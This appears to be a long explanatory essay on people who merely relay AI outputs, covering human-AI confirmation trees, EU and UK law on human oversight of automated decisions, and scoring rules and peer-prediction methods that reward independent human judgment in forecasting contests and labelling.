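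The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The advantage ranged from 0.2 points for classifying beer reviews to 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews. In four of the datasets, the uncertainty range for the advantage includes zero, so the average is better evidence than the tree's lead in all ten.

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the two arrangements differ in how they settle these disagreements. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer in those cases.

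| Dispute | Person who sees the AI's advice | Tiebreaker in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck to their own answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so they lost more than they gained.

This is evidence that not everyone with access to an AI will relay its answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who opened a chatbot usually submitted its answer even when it was wrong, but in these datasets people often ignored good advice. One possible reason is that in six of the ten datasets, they had already judged the same cases without the AI. People may be less willing to adopt an AI's answer after committing to their own. The AIs were also mostly specialised classifiers, with accuracies between 52% and 87%, and people might defer more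 readily to a better or more articulate system.

On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people, which matters a lot for oversight because the main purpose of a human check is to catch the AI's mistakes. The tree was about 10 points more accurate on cases the AI got right. Per 100 cases, it would overrule roughly eight fewer correct AI answers and let through roughly three more AI mistakes. If letting a mistake through is more than about three times as harmful as overruling a correct answer, AI-as-adviser may be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

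Tiebreakers rejected only 47% of the wrong answers because the cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people. The tree keeps people from copying the AI, but they can still find the same cases difficult. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody calls a tiebreaker.

Explaining the AI's answers did not reliably help advised people catch up with the tree. Four of the datasets tested explanations, under 16 conditions in total. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about level in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, little better than chance, and so were no use for settling disagreements with an AI that was right 87% of the time.

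### What happens when someone in the tree relays

If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, both people are right and the AI is wrong. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the tiebreaker are right.

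If people are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 86.25% of the time (0.6 + 0.1125 + 0.15), which is better than either alone, and 35% of cases go to a tiebreaker. If the first person relays the AI's answers, accuracy falls to 80% and no cases go to a tiebreaker.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 75% | None |
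| AI alone | 80% | None |
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 78.8% | None |
| Tree, both people independent | 86.25% | 35% |
| Tree, first person relays half the time | 83.1% | 17.5% |
| Tree, first person always relays | 80% | None |
| Tree, tiebreaker always relays | 80% | 35% |

The row for the advised person assumes the average behaviour in the ten datasets: switching to the AI's answer in 34% of disputes where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. At those rates, this person would do slightly better by relaying the AI's answers.

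A tiebreaker who relays the AI's answer does as much damage as a first reviewer who does, because every dispute is then settled in the AI's favour. This failure would be harder to notice because disputes continue and the organisation still pays a second person to settle them. When the first reviewer relays, disputes and costs fall, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. Disputes might also fall because the reviewers have improved or the cases have become easier, so the organisation would need to check some cases against known answers.

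Both people also have to be reasonably good compared with the AI. The tree improves on the AI alone when both people are right and the AI is wrong, and does worse when the AI is right and both people are wrong. It therefore beats the AI if

a/(1 − a) < (h/(1 − h))²

People who are right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1. The square of that is 9 to 1, so the tree beats any AI that is less than 90% accurate. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the threshold is about 94%. The bank's AI is 95% accurate, so a tree with two such reviewers would be right slightly less often than the AI, 94.4% of the time. With a tiebreaker who was right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy would rise to 96.7%.

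People and the AI make some of the same mistakes, which makes it harder for the hybrid confirmation tree to outperform other methods. In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested it on six datasets, including forecasts from ForecastBench. It beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, so an organisation that cared only about average accuracy should have relayed the AI's answers on each of them.

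An organisation might still prefer the tree because it wants a person to approve every decision, or because some mistakes are worse than others. For example, it can set the AI to flag more cases, so that two people must agree before a suspicious mole counts as harmless. Berger and colleagues also suggest reserving the most skilled people as tiebreakers, since only 20 to 49% of cases in their datasets needed one. People whose tiebreaker was a top performer did 6 to 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice, depending on their own ability. With a poor tiebreaker, they did 1 to 3 points worse.

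### What EU law requires of a human check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

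A person who relays an AI's outputs could have a working override button, a day's training and a printed warning about automation bias. They would then be able to disagree with the system, even if they never did. If Article 14 requires only the opportunity to oversee, relaying does not breach it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to reduce automation bias and not just warn people about it. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls reviewers' workload and working conditions, which also affect how carefully they check. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read a duty to counter the bias into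 it.

They also expect either duty to be hard to enforce. One approved mistake doesn't show that the reviewer was relaying, because a careful reviewer can miss it too. Courts would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine things like time stamps. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and a log of four-second approvals would be fairly good evidence of relaying.

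Sometimes it isn't clear whether the AI made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider says that no group's selection rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The reviewer might reasonably judge the process fair, since the difference is one person, and a court might use another test. It would therefore be hard to prove that a reviewer who approved the list had given in to automation bias.

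Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will therefore encourage people to overrule the AI too often. People can also show algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Evidence from Berger and colleagues makes excessive overruling a serious concern, because people in those datasets so often rejected good advice. But a warning to be sceptical might still help a reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, since that job gives people more reason to stop checking than a short experiment does.

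Article 14 is strictest about AI that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Two people who only relay the AI's match could sign off on it, but they would not have verified it. The rule doesn't clearly require either person to reach a judgment before seeing the AI's match, so both might start from the same suggestion. It exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

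None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. One reason, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in force and is harder for a relayer to satisfy. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company might hope to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve every decision.

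The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the court asked whether the automated score was decisive in the later loan decision. If it was, the score can count as an automated decision even though someone at the bank could have decided otherwise. Under that test, a loan officer who always relays the score would not take the process outside Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

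Some relaying is still legal. Article 22 allows automated decisions, with safeguards, when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the safeguards include the right to have a human intervene. If the person who intervenes just asks the same system again and repeats its answer, the applicant gains nothing from that right.

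Penalties can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's version of the GDPR addresses relaying most directly. Since a 2025 change in the law, it has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital using software to sort incoming patients by urgency. If nobody is meaningfully involved in applying the software's rating, the sorting is an automated decision.

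The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft as requiring a reviewer who has real authority, understands the basis of the AI's output and can challenge or override it. Rubber-stamping a recommendation is not enough. A nurse who relays every urgency rating would therefore fail the test, even with the authority and training to change them.

A nurse who considers difficult cases and relays the AI's output for the rest is harder to classify. The rules apply to decisions about individual patients, so some of the nurse's decisions would count as automated and others would not. The hospital's records might not distinguish them, so applying the safeguards to every patient would be safer.

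Under UK law, an organisation that fails the test can usually continue but must provide safeguards. The ICO's guidance says organisations with safeguards can automate decisions in a wide range of circumstances. The bigger risk may be that organisations don't realise the rules apply to them. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions.

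The draft may still change. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the regulator's successor, the Information Commission's Office, described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

These laws protect people affected by important decisions, so they have little bearing on a forecasting contest. An entrant who relays an AI's forecast of the Nepali election has not made an automated decision about anyone.

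### How oversight can make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the promise of oversight then gives governments false confidence and helps legitimise flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected.

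Suppose a welfare agency has an AI that wrongly refuses 20% of valid claims. The agency would probably not let it decide alone. If officials promise that caseworkers will catch four-fifths of the mistakes, the expected rate falls to 4%, and the system may be approved. But if the caseworkers just pass on the AI's decisions, the rate stays at 20%, which would probably have ruled the system out.

Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. The welfare agency could gather evidence about its staff by running a trial with planted errors to see whether caseworkers catch four-fifths of them or almost none.

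The criticism is less persuasive where the existing process is worse than the AI. If caseworkers alone refuse 25% of valid claims, claimants are better off on average with caseworkers who relay an AI that refuses 20%. Green's demand for evidence would still be useful, because it would let the agency defend the AI by citing its accuracy instead of a human check that doesn't work.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When something goes wrong, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

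One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude and made serious errors that stalled the plane. Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had shaped both the situation and their ability to deal with it. Pilots who usually rely on autopilot get little practice at taking over.

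A reviewer of AI decisions can also be under pressure to relay them. If a bank allows 2.4 minutes per loan application and criticises anyone who falls behind, it makes passing on the AI's decisions the easiest way to keep the job. Blaming the reviewer for one bad loan then lets the bank avoid responsibility for the workload it set. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented, had a weaker excuse, because he could easily have looked them up.

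Before deciding how much blame a reviewer deserves, it would therefore be reasonable to ask what they could have done. A reviewer who had enough time, information and authority but chose to relay the AI's output deserves a good deal of blame. If they lacked these, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

### What a relayer can still do

A person who relays an AI's individual answers can still stop the system. A loan officer who doesn't assess individual refusals may still notice that the AI has refused 90% of applicants since Tuesday, up from its usual 20%. The officer can stop it and call an engineer without being skilled at judging loans. But somebody has to watch the overall refusal rate, and an officer who sees only one application at a time could easily miss the change.

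People can also catch obvious errors with little effort. A glance might show that a diagnosis belongs to another patient or that a loan offer has three extra zeros. Strictly speaking, someone who looks for such errors is assessing the answer a little, not just relaying it.

A quick look could be well worth it if the worst mistakes are also the most obvious. Suppose five of the bank's 50 mistakes are gross errors, each costing 20 times as much as an ordinary one. Catching only those five reduces the error rate from 5% to 4.5%, but cuts the total cost by 69% (100/145). The benefit is much smaller if the costly mistakes look like ordinary answers, as they may when an AI explains each one fluently.

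Berger and colleagues also point out that human experts, unlike algorithms, can be held legally and ethically accountable for a decision. A refused applicant then has someone to question, and the person who signed has a reason to take care. But accountability doesn't give reviewers the time or knowledge they lack. It can improve decisions only if the managers who set the workload and chose the system are held accountable too.

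These replies support keeping people involved, though not necessarily in approving every case. If the bank's reviewers mostly pass on the AI's answers, the bank could let the AI decide routine applications and tell applicants so. The same staff could then handle appeals and judge a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's answers. In a sample of 100, reviewers who catch four-fifths of the AI's mistakes would find about four of the expected five. They would also raise some false alarms, which a more senior colleague could settle. Sampling would miss most of the applicants the AI wrongly refused, so the bank would need an appeals process that people can actually use.

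## How can organisers reward what people add to the AI?

A bank that asks its staff to judge applications without seeing the AI's answers has to give them a reason to do it well. If it pays them the same whether they think about an application or paste it into a chatbot, some will use the chatbot. Organisers of forecasting contests, paid surveys and peer review have the same problem.

An organiser who wants only accurate answers has no reason to stop people from relaying a good AI's answers, as long as those answers don't get too much weight when everyone's answers are combined. But an organiser who wants to find skilled people, or who needs independent judgments to check an AI, has to reward people more for thinking for themselves than for relaying the AI's answers. That is easier if the organiser eventually learns the right answers.

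### Paying for improvement on a published forecast

For questions that resolve, an organiser can publish an AI forecast and pay people for improving on it. Suppose the rate is $1,000 per point of improvement in Brier score and the AI gives an event an 80% chance. An entrant who submits the same 80% gets nothing, whether or not the event happens. An entrant who says 90% earns $30 if it happens and loses $170 if it doesn't.

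People still do best by reporting what they believe. Subtracting the AI's score from a proper score leaves it proper, because people can't change the AI's score.

Few people would enter a contest in which they could owe $170 on one question. But if the organiser cancels all losses, people can earn more by misreporting what they believe. Someone who agrees with the AI's 80% earns nothing by submitting it, while a forecast of 0% earns $640 if the event doesn't happen, which at a 20% chance averages $128. The organiser could instead give everyone an equal sum at the start and subtract losses from it, but people who only relay the AI's forecasts would lose nothing and keep the whole sum.

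Metaculus (2026) announced a contest of this kind alongside its spring Cup. Participants could link questions they thought affected one another, and Metaculus would run a separate bot with each person's links. It offered $5,000 in prizes, based on how these bots scored against a baseline bot with no links. Someone whose links added nothing would only match the baseline, however good the underlying AI was. Metaculus warned that the results would be noisy. A participant could also have asked a chatbot which questions to link.

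The reference forecast is hard to choose. If the published AI has an average Brier score of 0.15 and a relayer pays for a system that scores 0.14, the relayer earns $10 a question for having a better subscription. The organiser therefore needs a reference close to the best that entrants can buy, such as the median of several leading systems. The reference also has to be recent, because entrants can beat an old forecast by copying a newer one, as the copier line on ForecastBench showed.

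Scoring people against a strong reference can undervalue those who know something different. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that how much a language model's forecast adds to another forecast depends on the other forecast, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether to include it. The same should be true of people. Someone who is less accurate than the AI loses money under this scheme, even if their errors differ enough from the AI's that averaging the two forecasts would improve on the AI's alone.

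The organiser could instead pay for the improvement in that average. But then a person who believes 85% when the AI's forecast is 80% would do best to report 90%, which brings the average to 85%. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) discusses a more general version of this problem and concludes that a rule that pays forecasters for their marginal contributions must give up at least one other desirable property, because a contribution depends on which other forecasts are included. Under the paper's own rule, which pays for accuracy, one forecaster with a large weight in the combined forecast ranked only eighth in total reward.

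Small samples are a problem for any of these payments. Metaculus's professional forecasters answered 99 questions for the spring 2026 comparison with bots. Over 99 questions, the forecaster described earlier, who gained 0.01 per question, would be only about 1.7 standard errors ahead of the AI. Paying everyone in proportion to their results at least avoids having to decide who is truly better than the AI.

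### When only the winner gets paid

Most contests give prizes to the top few entrants. Subtracting the AI's score from everyone's leaves the ranking unchanged, so a prize for the most added value creates the same incentives as a prize for the best score.

Those incentives discourage honesty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

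Exaggeration is even more tempting when many entrants relay the same AI forecast. When a hundred people submit the AI's 80%, anyone who submits 85% will beat them all if the event happens. Entrants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

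Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a single winner without using chance can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each of n entrants has this chance of winning on a single question:

chance of winning = (1 + own score − average of the others' scores) / n

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. Honest reporting improves the forecaster's chances only slightly, and the winner is nearly random. For a contest with many separate questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

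The lottery doesn't discourage people from relaying AI forecasts. If everyone relays the same forecast, each person has a 1/n chance of the prize, and someone who relays a better AI's forecast has a slightly higher chance.

### Paying people to move the current forecast

A market scoring rule deals with copying more directly. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a single public forecast that anyone can change. Each person receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. With a logarithmic score, that gives

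payment = b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

where b sets how much money is at stake. Suppose b is $100 and the forecast starts at 60%. Ann moves it to 80%, Ben submits 80% too, and Carol moves it to 90%.

| Person | Forecast before | Forecast after | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 80% | $28.77 | −$69.31 |
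| Ben | 80% | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| Carol | 80% | 90% | $11.78 | −$69.31 |

Ben gets nothing because ln(0.8/0.8) is zero. If a thousand more people submitted 80%, the organiser would pay nothing extra, because the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts.

Ben earns nothing if he stops at the 80% he reached by himself, which may seem unfair. But if he has separate evidence as strong as Ann's, he should go higher. Her evidence raised the odds from 1.5 to 4, and his should raise them again to about 10.7, or 91%. He would then earn about $13 if the event happened. The rule therefore pays for a second opinion when it adds evidence, though Ben has to work out whether Ann used the same evidence as he did.

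Ann could still have copied her 80% from an AI. To avoid paying her for copying, the organiser can start the market at the AI's forecast. An organiser who believes the AI would also expect to pay less this way. If 80% is the right probability and traders eventually become certain of the outcome, starting at 80% costs $50 on average, compared with $69 for starting at 50%.

The AI's forecast will change with the news. If it rises to 90% overnight, the first person to relay the new figure expects to make about $3.70, and somebody with an automatic script will usually be first. The organiser could run its own script to enter the AI's updates before anyone else. A LessWrong post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, suggests lowering b once important information becomes public and the organiser can get it for free.

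Market scoring rules suit organisers who want accurate forecasts. They are less useful for measuring individual skill, because earnings depend on how early people arrive as well as how much they know. They also don't produce independent judgments, since everyone sees the current forecast before changing it.

### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Organisers can't pay for accuracy when there is no agreed answer, as when people label comments as toxic or say which of two essays they prefer. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores people by how much their answers reveal about other people's answers. If two people both read a comment carefully, one's answer should help predict the other's.

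People who relay the same AI also predict one another's answers, often better than careful readers do. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a version that gives no credit for agreement the AI can explain. It works as follows:

1. The organiser has an AI answer the questions.
2. The organiser groups the questions by the AI's answer, for example putting every comment that the AI called toxic in one group.
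3. For each of a person's answers in a group, the organiser picks someone else who answered the same question. The person gains a point if the two agree.
4. The organiser then picks a different question from the same group that the other person also answered. The person loses a point if their original answer matches the other person's answer to this different question.
5. The organiser averages the results within each group, then averages the groups, giving more weight to larger ones.

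When a question has more than two possible answers, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict.

Suppose the AI calls 100 comments toxic. Two careful readers each call 70 of them toxic and 30 harmless. They agree that 63 are toxic and 23 are harmless, so their answers match on 86% of the comments. If the organiser instead compares one reader's answer on one comment with the other reader's answer on a different comment, the answers match only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

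| Pair | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful readers | 86% | 58% | 0.28 |
| A copier and a careful reader | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A copier labels every comment in this group toxic. A careful reader labels 70% of them toxic, so the two agree 70% of the time whichever comments the organiser compares, and the copier's score is zero.

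The grouping is essential. Suppose the AI calls another 100 comments harmless, with the same pattern reversed. If the organiser pools all 200, two copiers still agree 100% of the time on the same comment but only 50% of the time on different comments, so they score 0.5, while two careful readers score only 0.36.

### How well it works on real labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of subjective labels. In one, workers on MTurk judged whether 3,459 social media comments about political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers also collected labels from five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

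The method resists every kind of cheating only if the organiser's AI answers account for nearly all the agreement between a cheater's AI answers and everyone else's. This assumption failed even within a single model, where two separate runs had something in common that a third run didn't explain.

A weaker assumption is enough to deter people who simply copy or guess on some of the questions. It requires two people's answers to be more closely related than a person's and an AI's, or two AIs', once the organiser has controlled for the AI's answers. This generally held when the organiser used the same model as the cheaters. For example, GPT-4's preferences initially predicted people's better than one expert's predicted another's, but worse once the researchers controlled for a separate run of GPT-4.

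An organiser usually won't know which model people are using. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each person's score with several candidate models and keeping the lowest.

To test how well the scores detect cheating, they replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing.

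| Labels | Peer prediction without AI answers | Peer prediction with AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic | 89% | 91% |
| Preferences between AI answers | 70% | 85% |

Allowing for the AI's answers made a large difference only for the preferences. It helped more when there were many copiers, because a few copiers already stand out. Some of the real workers may have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is. But at 85%, many honest workers will score below some cheaters, so the scores are better suited to adjusting payments than to accusing individuals.

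Someone who mixes real judgment with AI answers is harder to catch. If they copy the AI on a random half of the questions, their expected score halves, from 0.28 to 0.14 in the example. But if they read every comment and follow the AI only when they are unsure, they can score higher than someone who used no AI. For example, if they are unsure about exactly the seven comments that they would have called harmless and the other reader called toxic, their agreement rises to 93% and their score to 0.32.

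That might be the right result, because checking doubtful cases against an AI can be good work. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to distinguish productive use of AI from cheating. Their method is also meant for tasks where human judgment is the standard. If the AI is much better than people, most of the agreement between people that the AI can't explain may come from shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

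### Rewarding written reviews

Related methods reward reviews for what they contain. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a review by how much it helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. In a second version, the model also sees the reviewed paper's abstract, so a reviewer gains little by repeating it.

They tried this on reviews from ICLR 2020, written before chatbots were common. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and replacing it with one by GPT-3.5 lowered it more. But the differences varied widely. Going by the figures, GPT-4's review would outscore the human one about 36% of the time, even with the abstract included. A newer model might do better.

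In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) extend peer prediction to free-text answers, but they tested it on AI models, not people. Their basic proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how others will answer. They show that a large and varied enough group can approximately make up for differences in these beliefs.

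Organisers could also look for points that an AI would not have made. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim in a review with several AI reviews of the same paper. AI reviews tend to make the same points, while people make more unusual ones, even if they later use AI to improve the wording. The system misclassified fewer than 3.5% of AI-polished human reviews as fully AI-generated.

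When the test included only human and fully AI-written reviews, Sem-Detect caught 76% of the AI ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human ones. Even that low error rate would mean about 60 false accusations among 60,000 human reviews. *PeerReveal* (2026), which describes a newer detector, recommends treating its predictions as one signal among several, never as sufficient grounds for action.

Rewarding unusual text would be a mistake. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examined a measure that estimates human contribution from how unpredictable the text is to a language model. In one test, adding eight short random codes to a 200-word article raised its score by 51 points. Text as unpredictable as random characters would count as more than 90% human.

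### Simpler measures

Organisers can also change how they collect and combine answers. These measures are easier to run than peer prediction, but most depend on people's honesty or supervision.

| Measure | Main goal | How a relayer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a first judgment before showing the AI's | Independence | Consult another AI first |
| Ask people to disclose AI use | Accuracy of the aggregate | Lie |
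| Run separate tracks | Measuring people | Enter the track for people without AI |
| Hold supervised sessions | Measuring people | Memorise AI answers to questions announced early |
| Count one model's relayers once | Accuracy of the aggregate | Alter the copied number slightly |

If people record an answer before seeing the AI's, the organiser can check whether their final answer improves on it. The first answer also provides the separate human opinion that arrangements such as the hybrid confirmation tree need. But people may enter anything first if only the final answer affects their pay. The organiser can fix this by tossing a coin after entries close to decide which of the two answers to score.

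Experiments show that collecting first judgments is practical, but their participants usually had little reason to cheat. An entrant at home can open a chatbot before entering a first judgment.

People are more likely to disclose AI use if they lose nothing by it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), based on an experiment and survey at ICML, recommends giving reviewers concrete examples of what is allowed and letting them disclose uses beyond "polishing the review" without stigma. An organiser could pay people who disclose that they passed on AI outputs the same as everyone else, and use the disclosures only when combining forecasts.

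If disclosing AI use costs people money, many will probably hide it, as some of Xu and Malkin's participants seem to have done. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human free-text answers from AI-assisted ones, so organisers would have difficulty checking.

Separate tracks for people, AI and mixed teams would let an organiser compare all three on the same questions. The AI track is the easiest to police because staff can inspect the code, as Metaculus may do in its bot tournaments. The mixed track needs little policing because it allows AI. People who pass on AI outputs have the most to gain in the people-only track, where their competitors are weakest. An organiser who can't supervise that track should probably keep its prizes small.

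Organisers can also pay for reasons as well as forecasts. For a 2025 student contest with the research organisation RAND, Metaculus (2025) set aside $3,000 of the $10,000 prize pool for thoughtful comments. A comment that reports a new fact can make everyone's forecasts more accurate, whether a person or an AI found the fact. But the comment is weak evidence of the writer's skill, because an AI can write thoughtful comments too.

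Supervising people is the most reliable way to measure what they can do alone. An organiser could give a contest's finalists new questions and identical information packs, and film them working on paper, as the Kickstarter study did with its investors. But this leaves out much of what good forecasters do, such as finding sources and updating over several months. A test held in a single afternoon can also include only a few questions, so it could identify someone who has no idea how to forecast but could not reliably rank ten good forecasters. Research departments can use live blackboard talks in a similar way.

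### Counting one model once

An organiser who wants an accurate aggregate can let people relay AI outputs and treat everyone who relays the same model as a single source. Peer review has a similar problem. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews are much more alike than human ones, so three AI reviews of a paper are worth less than three human reviews that are individually as good.

Organisers who count a source only once need not give it the same weight as one person. In the earlier example, half of the hundred forecasters relay an AI with an error variance of 0.01. The table compares three ways to weight the AI against the fifty people who make their own forecasts.

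| Weight on the AI | Typical error if human errors are independent | Typical error if humans share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 votes of 100 | 5.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 1 vote of 51 | 2.8 points | 10.1 points |
| Best weight | 2.7 points | 7.2 points |

Reducing the AI to one vote nearly halves the typical error if people's errors are independent. But if people share a blind spot, this makes the aggregate much worse, because the AI no longer offsets that blind spot. The best weight for the AI is about 7% in the first case and 51% in the second, and the organiser needs past results to choose between these weights.

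The organiser also has to know who passed on the AI's forecasts. The simplest way to find out is to ask people to say so voluntarily. Checking for exact matches would miss altered copies and wrongly include people who reached the same number independently. Over several seasons, an organiser could instead estimate how closely each person's errors follow the AI's, and give less separate weight to the people whose errors follow them most closely. Small random changes to a copied forecast would not hide that pattern for long.
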